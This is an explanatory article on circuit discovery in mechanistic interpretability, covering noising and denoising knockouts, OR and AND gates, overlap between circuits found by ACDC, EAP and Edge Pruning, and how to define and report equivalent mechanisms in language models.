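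Whether a search finds both edges depends on the direction of the knockout. Noising starts from a normal prompt and replaces one output with its value on a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one output to its normal value. Suppose A1 and A2 are both 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Gate | B on normal prompt | B after noising A1 | B on corrupted prompt | B after denoising A1 |
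|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one edge at a time reveals AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates. Denoising reveals OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates.

Most discovery methods use noising. When two edges feed an OR gate, a greedy search such as ACDC keeps only the one it tests last. A search that trains a mask over the edges also tends to keep only one, because the other makes the circuit larger without improving its output. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the others are running, misses both.

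On this account, a smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. Ten OR gates with two edges each would give 2^10 = 1,024 smallest circuits, each containing only part of the same mechanism.

Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two directions. Their version of ACDC adds the change caused by noising an edge to the change caused by denoising it, and keeps the edge if the sum is large enough. In the OR gate, each edge scores 0 for noising and 1 for denoising, so both edges stay. In the mask-based search, they train one mask for each direction and average the two. They also classify the edges by comparing the circuits from the two directions. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges.

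Denoising also works on the two-chain network. It finds all four components, because restoring any one of them in a corrupted run restarts the rest of its chain.

Tests of the combined method used GPT-2 small, circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, and three tasks: indirect object, greater-than and grammar. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit contained more of the backups. When run alone, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, except that with EAP the combined circuits were more faithful.

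The circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on the indirect object task, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by 21.8 with ACDC and by 89.6 with the mask-based search. Two circuits of that size can disagree on up to 2,000 edges, so these reductions are about 1% and 4% of the maximum. Chen and colleagues report the reductions but not the averages themselves, so OR gates could account for most of the variation or very little of it.

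The classes of heads that the gates connect are better evidence for the gate account. In the indirect object circuit, the edges entering an OR gate almost always came from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined heads of different classes, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. Edges that bring the same kind of signal to the same place look much more like redundant parts of one mechanism than like separate mechanisms.

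The sorting assumes that the noising and denoising circuits should be equally large. If one is much larger, its surplus ADDER edges look like AND or OR edges. The three gates also do not cover components that cancel each other. In the six-component XOR network, noising or denoising either copy of x1 changes the output, so both copies would count as ADDER edges, even though removing them together changes nothing.

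### Stricter standards

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes an experiment that bears on whether its own standard is too loose. The researchers used Edge Pruning, a mask-based search that replaces the outputs carried by removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt. They trained some masks only to get the right answer to the task and others to minimise the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the model's.

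| Task | Training target | Lowest IoU | Edges in every circuit | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Task answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Indirect object | Whole distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Whole distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

The larger size of the whole-distribution circuits does not explain their overlap, because random circuits of either size for the indirect object task would have an IoU below 0.01.

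A stricter standard of faithfulness admits fewer circuits. Suppose edges p and q each add 2 to the logit of the right name, r adds 1 to the logit of an unrelated word, and the wrong name's logit is 0. If a circuit only has to give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, {p} and {q} are both faithful, though they share no edges. If it has to match the full network on every logit, only {p, q, r} is faithful.

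More than one circuit can pass again once the standard allows some error. For example, {p} and {q} both pass if each logit may be off by 2. Edge Pruning also allows some error, because it balances the divergence against the circuit's size instead of forcing the divergence to zero. This is one reason the overlap (IoU) is only 0.340, so two circuits of average size share only about half their edges. Another reason is that a standard based only on outputs can't choose between exact duplicates.

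Training the masks on the whole distribution also lowered accuracy, by more than 11 points on the docstring task, so the comparison is not purely between a loose standard and a strict one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that this target keeps edges that help to predict all the other words, so the circuits may agree mostly on general-purpose edges. That is plausible, and one could test it by removing the additional shared edges and checking whether the choice of name changes. But a target based only on the answer has the opposite weakness, because a circuit can meet it with any shortcut that ranks the two names correctly.

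### Search order and word frequency

Arbitrary details of the search also affect the result. The same researchers kept ACDC's threshold fixed and changed the order in which it visits the heads within each layer. With replacement values from a corrupted prompt, its circuits for the indirect object task averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges were in every circuit. With zero knockouts, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 edges were in every circuit. EAP gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts, and larger circuits overlapped less.

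They take these results as evidence against a single mechanism. However, an OR gate is enough to make ACDC's result depend on its search order, and small differences in estimated effects can change which edges EAP includes. These methods can therefore return different circuits whether the model has one mechanism or several.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits do different things. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training text, or from a control mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

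Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average IoU was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

To test whether band-specific edges had a specialised function, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions, or 97% as much. This ratio ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped much less with common ones. The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last word from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least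 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band.

Such results would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token indicates whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, knocking out the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and knocking out the MLP blocks after the first layer impaired only recall. They then ran the same search on these six models:

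| | Words of different frequency | Copying and recall |
|---|---|---|
| IoU within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| IoU between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms of this kind. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, edges specific to one band kept 94% to 99% of their benefit on the other bands.

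The transfer results still do not establish the single mechanism claimed in the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In the two-chain network, both chains work on every input. If ACDC found chain *a* for rare words and chain *b* for common ones, each circuit would transfer perfectly even though the network has two separate routes. The transfer results make specialisation by word frequency unlikely, but they do not rule out parallel routes that each handle all words. The paper reports direct evidence that the search is unstable and the circuits are interchangeable, but acknowledges that showing separate pathways inside the model would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

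Its search also kept or removed each edge at all word positions at once, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike.

### When high overlap misleads

Li and Subramani show that high overlap can be as misleading as low overlap. They studied six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units in at least half of the prompt circuits. They estimated the effects with EAP-IG (a refinement of EAP) and with relevance patching (RelP).

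| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Units are heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Units are neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The same prompts thus seem to share nearly all of a circuit or almost none of it, depending on the size of the units.

The consistent circuits of heads and blocks were not specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, since removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's.

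Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. If overlap measured similarity of mechanism, the mechanisms for addition and the indirect object task would be more alike than those of two circuits for the indirect object task. These figures depend on the method and the choice of units at least as much as on how the model works.

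Even when circuits share a head, that head may work differently in each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that a name mover head can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates while keeping its general role.

### What separate mechanisms would require

Low overlap cannot establish the claim in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that several mechanisms for one task are active together in the undamaged model. At least four further things would have to be true:

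- Neither circuit contains idle edges that make the overlap look low.
- Each circuit contributes to the answer in the intact model in roughly the way it does when run alone.
- The model can still do the task without either circuit, but not without both.
- The result holds under more than one kind of knockout and on new prompts.

The researchers' best-known pair of sheaves does not meet the third condition. Sheaf B does the indirect object task perfectly when run alone. Removing sheaf A from the full network leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but the network's accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the damaged network interferes with B.

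The search makes this outcome likely because it penalises any circuit whose removal leaves the model able to do the task. A fairer test would keep the shared edges and separately remove the 1,062 edges found only in A, the 1,193 found only in B, and both groups together. If there are two working mechanisms, the model should still do the task after either group is removed, but not after both are. That result would not show whether both mechanisms are normally active.

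To determine whether different circuits mean different mechanisms, researchers would have to measure each circuit's contribution in an unaltered run. The three-edge sheaf already gives reason to doubt that they do, since its only attention head normally pushes against the right answer.

Even if two circuits met all four conditions, they might still be duplicates that perform the same steps in different places. The copying and recall routes in the small transformers are clearly two mechanisms because they use different information. Classifying the two chains is harder and requires a definition of "the same mechanism".

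### What counts as the same mechanism

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition of equivalence for interpretations of whole models. An interpretation describes the algorithm that a model uses, and two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This lets researchers test whether two models work alike without first describing how either works.

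Their test creates a variant of each model by changing components that do not matter for the task, so that the variant should still use the same algorithm. It then checks whether each model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. After n rounds of two comparisons each, let s be the number of times the model's own variant was at least as close. The score is

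1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models work alike, the variant should win about half the comparisons, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If they work differently, it should win all of them, so s = 2n and the score is 0.

To check the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They generated 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. On the indirect object task, the averages were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

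The test compares different models rather than rival circuits inside one model. Researchers could perhaps adapt it by treating each circuit, with everything else knocked out, as a separate model. They would have to be careful with the variants. For the indirect object task, these come from changing components outside a known circuit, and if that circuit omits one arm of an OR gate, the changes can disable part of the mechanism.

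The answer also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. Any two models that give the same outputs are equivalent if the interpretation treats the whole network as a single step from input to output, but almost no two models are equivalent if it specifies every neuron's computation. The two chains are one mechanism if the interpretation specifies only that a signal passes through two stages, and two if it also specifies the components.

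The number of circuits depends on a similar choice, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found for addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun scored each edge by the effect of removing it, rather than classifying it as in or out of a circuit. Sun then compared the edge rankings for 64 kinds of problem, defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, and treated two rankings as equivalent if their correlation was above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds belonged to one family. At 0.6, there were roughly five families, and as the threshold approached 1, each kind had its own.

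Some of these divisions do match differences in behaviour. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from those with the longer number second, and reversing the order could change accuracy by more than 20 points. But the number of circuits still depends on the threshold, so a report that a model has five circuits for addition needs to state the threshold used.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

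Méloux and colleagues found dozens of perfect circuits in one tiny network, and ask whether having several explanations is a problem. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

By this definition, the explanations based on the a chain and the b chain are incompatible. But both chains can do the task, so the explanations contradict each other only if each also includes the claim that its chain is the one responsible.

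Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic option, which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the model well enough for a stated purpose. They cite a dispute over an intervention method that critics suspected of activating dormant pathways. Its defenders replied that they wanted explanations for prediction and control, and that the method's explanations still allowed both.

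Some uses require knowing more than one circuit, though. The circuit {a1, a2} is enough to predict the output of the undamaged two-chain network, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know every route, or at least a blocking set.

Those who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. The simplest criterion is to choose the sparsest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Under this theory, the summary must account for all the states of the detailed model, and there must be a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. In the two-chain network, this would rule out {a1, a2}, because it omits b1 and b2, which can do the task on their own.

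They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, as in cognitive neuroscience. Even then, the explanation may not be unique. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison fits two descriptions of one circuit better than it fits two circuits, because circuits made of different components should respond differently to knockouts, which researchers can test.

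### Choosing what to report

A researcher who has found several circuits can publish one of them, combine them, keep only what they share, or describe them all.

| Report | Two-chain network | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One small circuit | {a1, a2} | Backups and alternative routes |
| Union | {a1, a2, b1, b2} | Which combinations are sufficient |
| Shared core | Empty | Everything that has a substitute |
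| Whole family | {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | Brevity |

The union also contains every edge that any search included by mistake. The union of the 20 sheaves that do the indirect object task is about eight times the size of the average sheaf, and it does not distinguish useful alternatives from idle edges.

A shared core removes such noise but can be too small to do the task. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers also included all other outgoing edges from the same components, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. The conditions therefore shared most of the necessary components but not the connections between them, and a test on whole components would have made the core look nearly sufficient.

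The researchers recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This works less well if the alternatives are evenly matched. If three separate routes each appeared in a third of the runs, no edge would have a majority and the core would be empty. If one route appeared in 60% of runs, the core would contain only that route, with no indication that others exist.

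Listing the whole family avoids these losses, but the list can be enormous, and sampling circuits cannot establish that the list is complete. Labelling edges by gate type would shorten it. Ten OR gates with two edges each allow 1,024 smallest circuits, but 20 labelled edges, plus the AND and ADDER edges that all the circuits share, are enough to describe them all. Unlike a plain union, this description records which edges can replace each other. It is only as reliable as the labels, which depend on the size of the noising and denoising circuits and are wrong for components that cancel.
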